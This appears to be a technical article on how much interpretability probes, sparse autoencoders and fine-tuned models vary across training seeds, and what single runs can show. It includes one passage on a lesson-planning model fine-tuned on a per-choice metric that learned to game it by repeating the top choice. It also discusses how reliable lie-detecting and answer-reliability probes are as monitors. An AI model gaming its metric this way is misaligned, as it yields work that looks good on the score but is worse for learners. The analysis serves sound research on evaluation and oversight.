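A linear probe gives the same output, apart from rounding, whenever it reads the same activations. An activation oracle answers in text, and if it samples that text at random, the same weights can get different scores on the same items. Any probe's score can also vary this way if its test labels come from sampled answers, as Liu and colleagues' labels do.

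Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this kind of variation in language models that solve mathematics problems. They evaluated nine models 20 times each, keeping the weights fixed and changing only the seed used to sample answers. One of their tests, AIME'24, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report a standard deviation between evaluations of 5 to 15 points, although most of the AIME'24 values in their main results table are below 5. For example, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7 ± 4.8 over ten evaluations.

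Wang splits the item variance into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from sampling the answers. With one training run and m sampled answers per item, the variance of the score becomes

σ_run² + σ_data²/n + σ_pred²/(mn)

where σ_data describes how much the expected result varies from item to item, and σ_pred how much it varies when the model answers the same item again.

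With one answer per problem, the distilled model's accuracy of 28.7% on 30 problems has a standard error of 8.3 points. Variation between repeated evaluations contributes 4.8 points and the choice of problems contributes 6.7 (their squares add up to the square of the total). Averaging ten evaluations reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 and the total to 6.9. More evaluations cannot bring the total below 6.7, and none of these figures includes σ_run.

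Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation. This is a good way to get a more stable score, but Wang objects to using the spread between evaluations as the only error bar, because it leaves out variation from the choice of questions. For a probe trained once, it also leaves out variation from training. "Mean ± standard deviation over ten seeds" can describe ten training runs or ten evaluations of the same weights, and only ten training runs provide an estimate of σ_run.

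## How far probes differ from seed to seed

Three studies have measured how much a probe's score changes with the seed, using test data of the same kind as the training data. Their standard deviations range from zero to more than six percentage points.

### Five runs of a large probe

The largest of these probes, from *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), has about 25 million weights. It is designed to find each claim in a language model's answer and estimate the model's uncertainty about it. To label the claims, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to every prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether each answer supported or contradicted a given claim. A claim's label is the fraction of the answers addressing it that contradict it. For AUROC, a claim counts as positive if that fraction is at least half.

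They trained a probe for each of five base models with seed 42, then retrained each probe with four other seeds, keeping the labels and test items the same. For Qwen3-14B, the training set had 17,494 answers with about 256,000 labelled claims, and the test set had 2,000 answers with 31,332 claims.

| Base model | Headline AUROC (seed 42) | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
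| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.014 |

These spreads are small, but they are larger than the sampling error from the test set. If about one claim in seven is positive, as in the random sample that Zhang and colleagues gave to human annotators, the standard error with 31,332 claims is only about 0.003. The true error is probably a little higher, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. An error bar based on the test items alone would still leave out most of the uncertainty about the method.

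The headline score is above the five-seed mean for every base model. If seed 42 were an ordinary seed, the chance of that would be roughly 1 in 32. Tuning probably explains this. The researchers tried 24 to 28 combinations of settings for each base model, and seed 42 was their default. Picking the best combination under one seed favours settings that happen to work well with that seed, so some of the advantage disappears when the seed changes. For Mistral-7B, the published mean and standard deviation imply that seed 42 was the best of the five, and the other four averaged about 0.878.

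The large probe still outscores its strongest rival when its mean score replaces the headline score. The rival, a three-layer network that receives the correct boundaries of each claim, scored 0.881 on Qwen3-14B, well below the large probe's mean of 0.930. On Mistral-7B, using the mean cuts the lead from 0.045 to 0.021, and the rival has only one reported score.

Smaller differences are less certain. Qwen3-4B has the highest headline score of the five base models but only the third-highest mean. A refinement step, which makes a second pass over the probe's first estimates, raised AUROC on Qwen3-14B from 0.933 to 0.939. If both versions vary as much as the final probe does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.010, so a gain of 0.006 could easily be chance. All three additions to the basic design together raised the score by 0.032, which is much harder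 to attribute to the seed.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that varying the settings is more informative than varying the seed, which they say mostly captures "initialization noise". For Qwen3-4B, the middle half of the scores across the settings they tried spanned 0.024 AUROC on the development data. But the standard deviation across seeds for that model was 0.017, and if scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation, their middle half would span 0.023. Unless they repeated each setting with several seeds, much of the apparent sensitivity to settings could be seed variation.

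### Forty-eight sentences and three seeds

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used much less data in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. They trained probes on a base model's hidden states to predict who will leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. Because they had so few, they used leave-one-out testing, training a logistic regression on 47 sentences and testing it on the remaining one, until every sentence had been tested.

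Lu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with three seeds on each of seven base models. For each model, they compared the seeds at the layer and token positions with the best average accuracy. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0 to 0.064. It was largest for the base Gemma-4 E4B, where the probes scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 (29, 23 and 30 of 48 sentences). They computed the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as in the usual estimate, raises the largest value to 0.079.

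At the other extreme, the probes for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct got 30 sentences right with every seed, though not necessarily the same 30.

Most of the observed variation between seeds could be luck with particular sentences, and even the probes with a spread of 0.079 may be about equally good. Jordan's formula for two-class tasks predicts a spread of 0.067 between equally good runs with a 43% error rate on 48 items. The formula also comes close for the instruction-following version of Gemma (0.060 expected, 0.064 observed) and for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct (0.040 and 0.043). The two Llama models varied less than it predicts. The comparison is rough because Jordan assumes a calibrated group of networks and one fixed training set, while leave-one-out testing changes the training set for every item.

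That luck affects one of the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy with two others: the model's accuracy when it answers a question about the sentence, and that of a "readout" that feeds an intermediate hidden state straight into the model's output layer. They report that, for all seven models, the probe does at least as well as the readout, and the readout at least as well as the model's own answers. Qwen3-14B Instruct clearly fits this ordering. Its probes got 48, 47 and 47 sentences right, while its own answers averaged 38. For the base version of Gemma, however, the main table uses the seed that scored 0.604, which ties with the readout. The three-seed average is 0.569, which is below the readout and about level with the model's own answers (0.562).

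Lu and colleagues treat Gemma as a special case because of its architecture, so their argument doesn't depend on this model. But they also say they have ruled out variation in probe training as an explanation, and they haven't done so for Gemma.

### A hundred seeds on a board game

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found a far smaller spread in an older study, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a linear probe and a two-layer probe to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and repeated the experiment 100 times with different seeds.

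The standard deviation of the error rate ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points for the linear probes and from 0.03 to 0.10 for the two-layer probes. At the seventh layer of the model trained on randomly generated games, the linear probe was wrong on 22.2% of squares and the two-layer probe on 1.7%. This 20.5-point gap is about 200 times the largest standard deviation, so one run of each probe would have been enough to establish it.

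Li and colleagues don't specify which random choices the seed controlled. If the seed didn't change the split between training and validation data, their figures reflect only the randomness in fitting the probe.

### Why the spreads differ

Lu and colleagues' probes are logistic regressions trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay would make the training loss strictly convex, with a single lowest point that doesn't depend on the starting weights. Each probe has roughly a thousand weights or more and only 47 training sentences, so many different sets of weights can classify those sentences perfectly. Once a set does so, making all its weights larger reduces the loss further, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Training stops after 100 passes through the data, at weights that still depend on where they started. Two such probes can therefore agree on every training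 sentence but disagree on the sentence left out.

This explanation is an inference from the training recipe, and Lu and colleagues did not test it. Refitting with weight decay would be a quick check.

Convexity can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' two-layer probes varied no more than their linear ones, even though a two-layer probe's error has many low points. The amount of data may matter more. Every move in a game of Othello gives a new board position, and the researchers could generate millions of games. With plenty of examples for each weight, different runs are less likely to learn different rules.

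Capacity, the range of rules a probe could learn, has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues' probe has about 95 weights for every labelled claim, which may be why its scores vary more than those of the Othello probes even though its training set is fairly large. Zhang and colleagues link the wider spread on Qwen3-4B to that base model's smaller capacity. This explanation is less convincing because Mistral-7B, a larger model, has almost as wide a spread.

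The three studies differ in task, probe and measure of success, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. Anyone borrowing a value of σ_run should take it from the probe most like their own. For a probe with many layers, that is the one used by Zhang and colleagues.

### When some runs fail

The largest probes are themselves language models, so they can also be compared with fine-tuned language models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on 13 language tasks, using five seeds per task.

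The paper calls its measure of spread "variance", but the formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations in percentage points. The highest is 18.22, for one version of RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A reader who took that for a variance would calculate a standard deviation of 4.3 points, less than a quarter of the real one. The formula also divides by the number of runs, as Lu and colleagues do. The usual correction, dividing by one less than the number of runs, would raise 18.22 to 20.4.

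The standard deviation was 1.1 points or less on nine of the 13 tasks and above 12 on three. Training set size explains little of this difference. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between training set size and standard deviation across the tasks. Two versions of RTE, from different benchmark collections, had about 2,500 training examples each, but the standard deviation was 0.47 points on one and 18.22 on the other.

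The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, was twice as high for the unstable version. That version's accuracy averaged 69.6% on a question with two possible answers, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so some runs probably learned almost nothing while others did well.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two probes that each score 84% accuracy on a two-class test might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might make entirely different ones and disagree on 32% of the items.

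Zhou and colleagues measured how much runs differ by comparing every pair. Their consistency score is the share of items on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over the ten pairs from five seeds. For the stable version of RTE, consistency was 92.8%, so two runs disagreed on about 20 of the 277 test items, although their numbers of correct answers typically differed by only two.

More training data doesn't remove the differences between runs. QQP, a task of judging whether two questions ask the same thing, has more than 360,000 training examples and the lowest standard deviation of any task, 0.07 points. Two runs typically differed by about 45 correct answers out of 40,430, but they gave different answers on about 1,600 items (4%). On both tasks, one run correctly answered roughly a quarter of the items that the other got wrong.

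These figures come from fine-tuned classifiers, and those for a particular probe could be higher or lower. Disagreement between runs on individual items matters for any probe whose user acts on single outputs. A laboratory that uses a probe to estimate a benchmark average can mostly ignore disagreements that cancel out, but a reviewer who wants to know why a probe flagged one answer can't, because another run of the same procedure might not have flagged it. Standard deviations of accuracy or AUROC don't measure this disagreement, so researchers who train several probes should also compare their outputs item by item.

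### Same activations, different features

The main result of training a sparse autoencoder is usually its dictionary of features, which researchers read as a description of what the base model represents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a different seed produces the same dictionary. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the initial weights.

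Comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features, because feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose measured the cosine similarity of these vectors between runs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

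Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42%.

The definition is strict, and a looser threshold would raise these percentages. The share hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose instead paired each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary. Most pairs were either clearly alike or largely unrelated, so a cut-off is more reasonable than it would be if the similarities were spread evenly.

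Adding runs only slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap also depends on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. It fell when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The autoencoders with the low figures use TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. An older design, which penalises the total activity of the features, gave more overlap. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared, using the older design and smaller dictionaries. The 30% figure therefore applies to one kind of large autoencoder, and another kind could have much more overlap.

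Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training error, made worse by the abrupt cut-off in TopK. More than one dictionary could work. For example, suppose a model's activations often contain one direction for legal text and another for abbreviations. An autoencoder could learn the two separately, or use one entry for abbreviations in legal text and reconstruct many of the same activations. Reconstruction error alone may not determine which of these a run learns.

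Some of the unshared features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Features that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared only once also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was right 86.5% of the time. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else.

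A feature list from one run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some concept, since a run with a different seed might have found it. This is a problem for the hope of listing all of a model's features to check that it will never lie, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier interpretability research. Researchers can make better-supported claims about a feature they have found and tested, because they can check directly which texts activate it, even if a second run would not find it.

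Using the same seed for every training run can hide how much results differ between seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

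Natural language autoencoders may have a similar weakness. If two wordings lead to equally good reconstructions, training does not favor the more accurate one, and a pattern learned from the summaries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use in the first stage could persist through the rest of training. A phrase that recurs in one autoencoder's descriptions may therefore come from the base model's activations or from those summaries. Repeating the training with a new seed but the same summaries would not show which, because every run would begin with the same pattern.

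## Which claims one run can support

Variation between seeds undermines only some of the claims made from a single run. The safest claim is that a probe with a certain score exists. When Liu and colleagues' Submodel probe scored 0.789, that run showed that at least one set of weights can predict a model's success this well from its hidden states on the prompt. This would remain true even if all later runs did worse. It also refutes the claim that the hidden states contain no such information. The error bar computed from the test items is the right one here, provided nobody used those items to choose the probe.

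A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a bad seed or an unsuitable training procedure may have caused the failure. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on a group of public datasets with 100 seeds per dataset, and its median AUROC was 0.814. Logistic regression in an earlier study had reached 0.944 on the same datasets. They attributed the gap to learning rates and other settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Every seed used those settings, so adding seeds would not have exposed the problem.

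### The smallest difference two runs can show

Most papers want to show that one method beats another. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, their scores follow a normal curve with the same seed standard deviation σ, and researchers train each method once. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2σ. A normal variable lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its average 5% of the time. The two runs are therefore distinguishable at the 5% level only if

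|A − B| > 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ

Equally good methods show smaller gaps more than one time in twenty. The true threshold is slightly higher because this calculation ignores test-set error.

Liu and colleagues don't report how much their probes' results vary across seeds, so applying the rule requires a standard deviation from another study. The largest that Zhang and colleagues found for their own many-layered probe was 0.017, which gives a threshold of 0.047.

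| Compared with the full Submodel probe (0.789) | Average AUROC | Gap | Gap in units of σ | Above 0.047? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.581 | 0.208 | 12.2 | Yes |
| LoRA probe | 0.676 | 0.113 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Submodel probe, first 8 layers | 0.701 | 0.088 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Submodel probe, first 16 layers | 0.773 | 0.016 | 1.0 | No |

Two equally good designs would differ by 0.016 or more about half the time. Roughly two thirds of that gap comes from one benchmark, MBPP, which has only 250 test problems. On MMLU, which has about 14,000, the 16-layer version did better (0.694 against 0.674). Liu and colleagues conclude that the first 16 layers hold most of the useful information and that stopping at 8 layers loses a good deal of it. Both conclusions fit the table, but the table doesn't prove that 32 layers beat 16.

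A gap above the threshold rules out the seed as the explanation, but not other causes. The linear probe scored 0.504 on GSM8K and 0.471 on MATH, no better than guessing. Perhaps no linear probe could do better on these benchmarks, or perhaps this way of fitting one works badly, as happened to Kramár and colleagues. The comparison shows that one training procedure beats another, but not how well linear probes can do in general.

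### Borrowing a standard deviation

Anyone who uses Zhang and colleagues' figure is assuming that the Submodel probe varies as much as a different probe, on a different task, with a different base model. The two groups also calculated their scores differently. Zhang and colleagues computed one AUROC from more than 31,000 claims, while Liu and colleagues averaged six AUROCs, one of them from 64 programming problems. The borrowed figure could be too high or too low, because averaging removes some of the noise that small test sets add.

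The gap with the linear probe would fall below the threshold only if σ were above 0.075, more than four times the borrowed value. Among the probes and language models in the previous section, spreads that large came only from a 48-sentence test and from fine-tuning tasks on which some runs failed. The result of the 16-layer comparison is much more sensitive to σ, since its gap would exceed the threshold if σ were below 0.006. Zhang and colleagues' figures ran from 0.005 to 0.017 depending on the base model, so the result depends on which figure one borrows.

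The factor of 2.8 is also correct only if σ is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimated each σ from five runs, and using the t distribution to account for such a small sample raises the factor to 3.9. With a σ of 0.017, the threshold becomes 0.067, and the first three gaps in the table still exceed it. The 16-layer gap is now too small even with their smallest σ, which gives a threshold of 0.020.

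Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their results vary between training runs, so readers have to guess. In the NeurIPS author checklist, they answer "No" to the question about error bars, saying that aggregated metrics do not require them. But an average over six benchmarks can vary between training runs too.

### How many runs a smaller difference needs

The threshold applies to the gap that researchers observe. If the true difference between two methods is exactly 2.8σ, chance will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. Researchers therefore usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, Δ. The number of runs they need in each arm (each of the conditions they compare) is

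n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

One run per arm is enough only when the true difference is about 4σ or larger. Detecting a difference of 2σ takes 4 runs per arm, 1σ takes 16, and 0.5σ takes 63. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it also assumes that σ is known.

If the true gap between the 16-layer and full Submodel probes equals the observed gap and σ is 0.017, settling the question would take about 17 runs of each probe. That means 32 more runs, or up to 80 hours at the published rate. Five runs of each would probably not be enough.

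Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) made this calculation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* after discovering how much their own results varied. They were fine-tuning open language models to reason in Greek using low-rank adaptation, as in the LoRA probe. They spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes before retraining one configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions, a range of 7.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This variation overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

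They estimated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per arm and a 3.2-point effect about 40, more than they could run. The formula above gives 8 and 30. Their estimates are higher because they wanted a 90% chance of detection, which raises the constant from 15.7 to 21.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare their effects with the 7.7-point range, which is too lenient a standard. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, two single runs must differ by 12.2 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level. An effect of 9 points would have exceeded the range but could still easily have been due to chance.

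Three runs give only a rough idea of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 seeds per arm at the lower figure and about 400 at the upper. A normal curve may not describe the variation well, because two runs nearly agreed and the third collapsed. One collapse in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from 1% to 91%.

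Single runs are more informative when many of them bear on the same question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained 15 versions of the model. Six learned only from examples with written-out reasoning, and nine went through a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6% and the second 66.7%, and the model from the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. If the number of phases made no difference, the probability of a split this extreme would be 0.0008. But the training data also changed during the project. When they compared only models trained on the same version of the data, the p-value rose to 0.125, in a test so small that it could not have fallen below 0.0625.

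The same approach applies to Liu and colleagues' seven Submodel probes, which were trained at successive checkpoints of the base model and scored 0.751, 0.766, 0.769, 0.773, 0.769, 0.774 and 0.778 on the final checkpoint. No two scores differ by the 0.047 needed to tell them apart. But the scores rise with only one pair out of order, and only 7 of the 5,040 possible orderings are that close to a steady rise. Probes trained on later checkpoints therefore probably predict the final one better, although the results can't show by how much any one probe beats the next.

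### When the effect is total

The best argument for relying on a single run is that some effects are too complete for a lucky seed to explain. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) make this argument about a language model that plans lessons. For each learner, the model designs five activities and makes five choices about each one, such as how much support to give. They built a metric that scores each choice separately against the learner's situation and averages the scores. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on examples that maximised this metric.

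Because the metric scores each activity separately, a plan gets the highest score by repeating the best choice in all five activities. The fine-tuned model did this in 100% of cases at all four ranks tested (1, 4, 8 and 16), where the rank sets how complex a change the added matrices can make. It did so again on 200 cases that were not in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model produced no fully repetitive plans on the training cases.

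Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained each condition once, without fixing the seed. They accept that, as a result, they can't separate differences between ranks from the effects of random initial weights, but argue that their main finding doesn't depend on such differences.

The reported conclusion about collapse is largely right, although the evidence is narrower than "100% of cases" suggests. Only four training runs bear on whether the result depends on the seed. If we treat the four ranks as repeats of one procedure, and a fraction q of all runs collapses, the chance that all four collapse is q⁴, which is below 5% when q is under 47%. The runs therefore rule out collapse as a rare accident, but on their own they are compatible with a procedure that escapes it a third of the time.

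The 200 new cases don't narrow this down, because they test weights that were already trained. They rule out a different explanation, that the model had memorised its training answers. With no exceptions in 200 cases, the true exception rate for that trained model is probably below 1.5%.

Another seed would be unlikely to change the outcome, because every training example repeated the same choices five times and any run that learned its examples would repeat them too. This also makes the collapse less surprising, since the model was copying its training data. The broader conclusion, that a metric of this form rewards repetition, follows from the algebra and does not depend on any training run.

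Smaller comparisons in the study don't have this protection. The share of the fine-tuning change that fell in the model's output layer was 75% at rank 1, 92% at rank 4, 89% at rank 8 and 93% at rank 16. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz make no claim about such differences, which are also hard to interpret because the training settings made the size of the update vary with the rank. The same caution should apply to four more models they trained, also once each, on more varied examples. The output layer's share was between 66% and 80% for three of these and 41% for the fourth. They take this as evidence that varied examples force deeper changes in the network, but the ranges for the two groups overlap.

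The size of the harm is also less certain than its direction. Educators rated the lesson plans for 30 learners at 4.46 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 3.03 afterwards, and all the later plans came from the single rank-8 model. Another run would probably lower the ratings too, but not necessarily by 1.43 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an effect of similar strength, and they ran the training with three seeds. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) was in Greek. Afterwards, the typical trace was entirely in Greek in all three runs. They point out that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary, which partly explains this stability. Trace length is more convincing evidence that the runs agree. It averaged 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs, compared with a median of 1,010 before fine-tuning. But a complete change in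 one measure doesn't mean that a single run is enough to estimate the others. The share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3% in the same runs.

### The best of several runs

All these calculations assume that researchers did not choose the reported run for its score, but Picard's main worry was that they sometimes do. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. With a σ of 0.017, reporting the best run would give a method that is no better than its rival an average advantage of 0.026 AUROC with 10 runs, or 0.043 with 100.

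Reporting only the best of several runs also distorts comparisons. The best of ten runs will beat a single run of an equally good method 10 times out of 11. The gap will exceed 2.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs, about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% if each method were run once. Researchers who tune their own method at length and run the baseline once can produce such a gap unintentionally.

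Kramár and colleagues disclosed this kind of selection and measured its effect. They trained each design of their Gemini probe with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest validation loss (their weighted error rate), and reported that probe's results on separate test data. The test data differed in kind from the validation data, so a seed that did well in validation would not necessarily do well on the test.

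Choosing the seed that did best on validation data lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. Two designs with very unstable results account for most of that average, and the median improvement across the ten designs was only 0.003. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed.

The choice of probe design mattered far more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a median-seed loss of 0.064 for the plain linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, a gap 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. Their detailed results give 0.027 for the best design, which hardly changes the comparison. They recommend putting more effort into finding a good design than a good seed, while still training with several seeds.

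Choosing the seed on the test data would have given an average improvement of 0.021, nearly three times as large as the one from choosing on validation data. It would also have changed the ranking of the designs. The design with the lowest median loss had a median of 0.027, and its best seed had a loss of 0.022. Another design had a median of 0.038, but its best seed had a loss of 0.018. A paper that reported only the best test result for each design would have recommended the second one, which usually does worse.

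An automated search can also favor a design because of a lucky seed. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to generate and score about 2,500 designs, and the best validation score improved sharply early in the search. They believe much of this improvement came from "climbing randomness", since some designs drew better seeds. To reduce the problem, they had the system score each design with several seeds.

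To compare probe designs fairly, Kramár and colleagues treated selecting the best seed as part of the method. They estimated how often one design would beat another on the test data if someone trained each with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data. They did this by repeatedly resampling the 100 trained probes for each design and reapplying the selection rule.

The probe Kramár and colleagues selected for further work averages its scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It beat both linear baselines in every resample and the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples. AlphaEvolve's design beat the attention probe in more than 96%, and a variant of the selected probe that takes the highest single-token score did so in a little over 91%. Kramár and colleagues describe all three as significantly better than every baseline, but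 the variant's 91% is below the usual 95% threshold.

Even with 100 seeds, Kramár and colleagues could not rank the three leading designs. The selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51% of resamples and the variant in 48%. They conclude that identifying the best design would take more seeds or a larger test set. One run of each design would still have produced a top score, but it would not have shown which design was best.

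These percentages apply when someone trains 100 probes and keeps one. A reader who trains a single probe should expect a result closer to the median seed's, and for unstable designs the difference is large. One such design had a median loss of 0.076, but the seed chosen on validation data had a loss of 0.045.

The sweep also gives another estimate of the standard deviation that could be borrowed. On the public datasets, the best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. If the best of 100 lies 2.5 standard deviations above the median, σ is about 0.004, a quarter of the figure used for the Submodel probe. The detection threshold would then be 0.012, and the gap between the 16-layer and full versions would exceed it.

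## Zero-shot tests of a probe trained once

Researchers who can train a probe only once often also test it on new data, as Liu and colleagues did with later checkpoints. If the probe still works, its success seems less likely to be due to a lucky seed. The test is good evidence about that particular probe but very little evidence about how another training run would turn out, because scores on new data can depend on the seed much more than scores on familiar data do.

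### How the test works

The researcher first freezes the probe's weights. The other choices must stay fixed too, including the layer the probe reads and the threshold above which its output counts as a warning. The base model then processes the new inputs, the probe reads the activations, and the researcher compares the probe's outputs with the correct labels.

The score needs to beat chance for the weights to be useful on the new data, and to beat a baseline that needs no training for the probe to have been worth building. If the probe predicts whether an answer is right, a natural baseline is the probability the base model gave its own answer. This baseline is not fitted to any data, so a change of training data cannot make it worse. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed earlier tests of such probes and found that 46% left out a strong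 baseline of this kind.

When a probe fails on new data, training a fresh one on part of that data can help show why. If the fresh probe does well, the activations contain the information and the old probe failed to detect it. If the fresh probe also does badly, the activations may not contain the information.

A good score shows that these weights transfer to this data, and we can calculate its error bar from the test items in the usual way. It doesn't show whether weights from another training run would transfer too. At the 5% significance level, one success rules out only training procedures whose runs would pass less than 5% of the time. Testing the same probe on ten new datasets adds no information about other runs, because all ten scores come from one set of weights, just as Hurlbert's bags of leaves all came from one spot in the lake.

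A good score also doesn't show what the probe detects. A probe meant to detect lies might instead detect long-winded writing, and it would still score well on any dataset where the lies are more long-winded than the true statements.

### Five distances from the training data

Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a framework for measuring how quickly probes fail as the data change. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are, which took over 10,000 hours of processor time. They kept the test data fixed and made the training data less and less similar to it. Every probe learned from 1,800 examples, so the amount of training data cannot explain the differences.

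Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It imagines a user who discards answers one by one, starting with the one the probe is least sure of, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under that curve gives

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

where A_random comes from discarding answers at random and A_ideal from discarding the worst answers first. A perfect probe therefore scores 1, chance is 0 (not 0.5, as with AUROC), and a negative score means that the probe tends to discard good answers and keep bad ones.

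The table gives results for three probes on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets with short answers. SAPLMA is a small network that reads hidden states, here from the middle layer. Uhead is a small transformer that reads the base model's attention patterns and word probabilities. HUQ-SATMD combines a probe based on distances between hidden states with the untrained baseline, the probability of the whole answer.

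| Training data | SAPLMA | Uhead (two layers) | HUQ-SATMD | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

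SAPLMA and Uhead are tied on familiar data but more than 0.6 apart on data from a different task, a gap no one could have predicted from their original scores. The scores don't fall steadily, though. SAPLMA does worse after training on one dataset from the test task than after training on several from a different task, perhaps because a single dataset offers too little variety. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their five steps mix several kinds of change, such as the task, the subject and the length of the answers.

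They tested eleven probe configurations on Llama and on Gemma-2-9B. With short answers, only HUQ-SATMD on Llama beat the untrained baseline at any of the four shifted steps, scoring 0.59 to the baseline's 0.57.

Stacey and colleagues then built a hybrid that gives the baseline more weight the further an input lies from the training data. On Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either the probe or the baseline alone. In the three hardest settings it scored 0.57, the same as the baseline, because it uses only the baseline for distant inputs.

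With long answers, such as summaries, the baseline is no better than chance, so beating it means little. SAPLMA scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. Some of this drop may come from the labels, which were based on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well each answer agrees with a reference text. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, the SAPLMA probe trained on several other datasets scored 0.04 with AlignScore labels and 0.32 when a language model judged the answers instead.

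### The seed matters more on unfamiliar data

All these scores come from one seed. Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on Llama with five seeds in three of the settings. In an appendix, they report results for SciQ, a set of science questions, and for an average over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| Probe and test data | Training data | Reported seed | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
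| Middle layer, SciQ | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle layer, SciQ | Several others, mixed tasks | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Middle layer, SciQ | Several, different task | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
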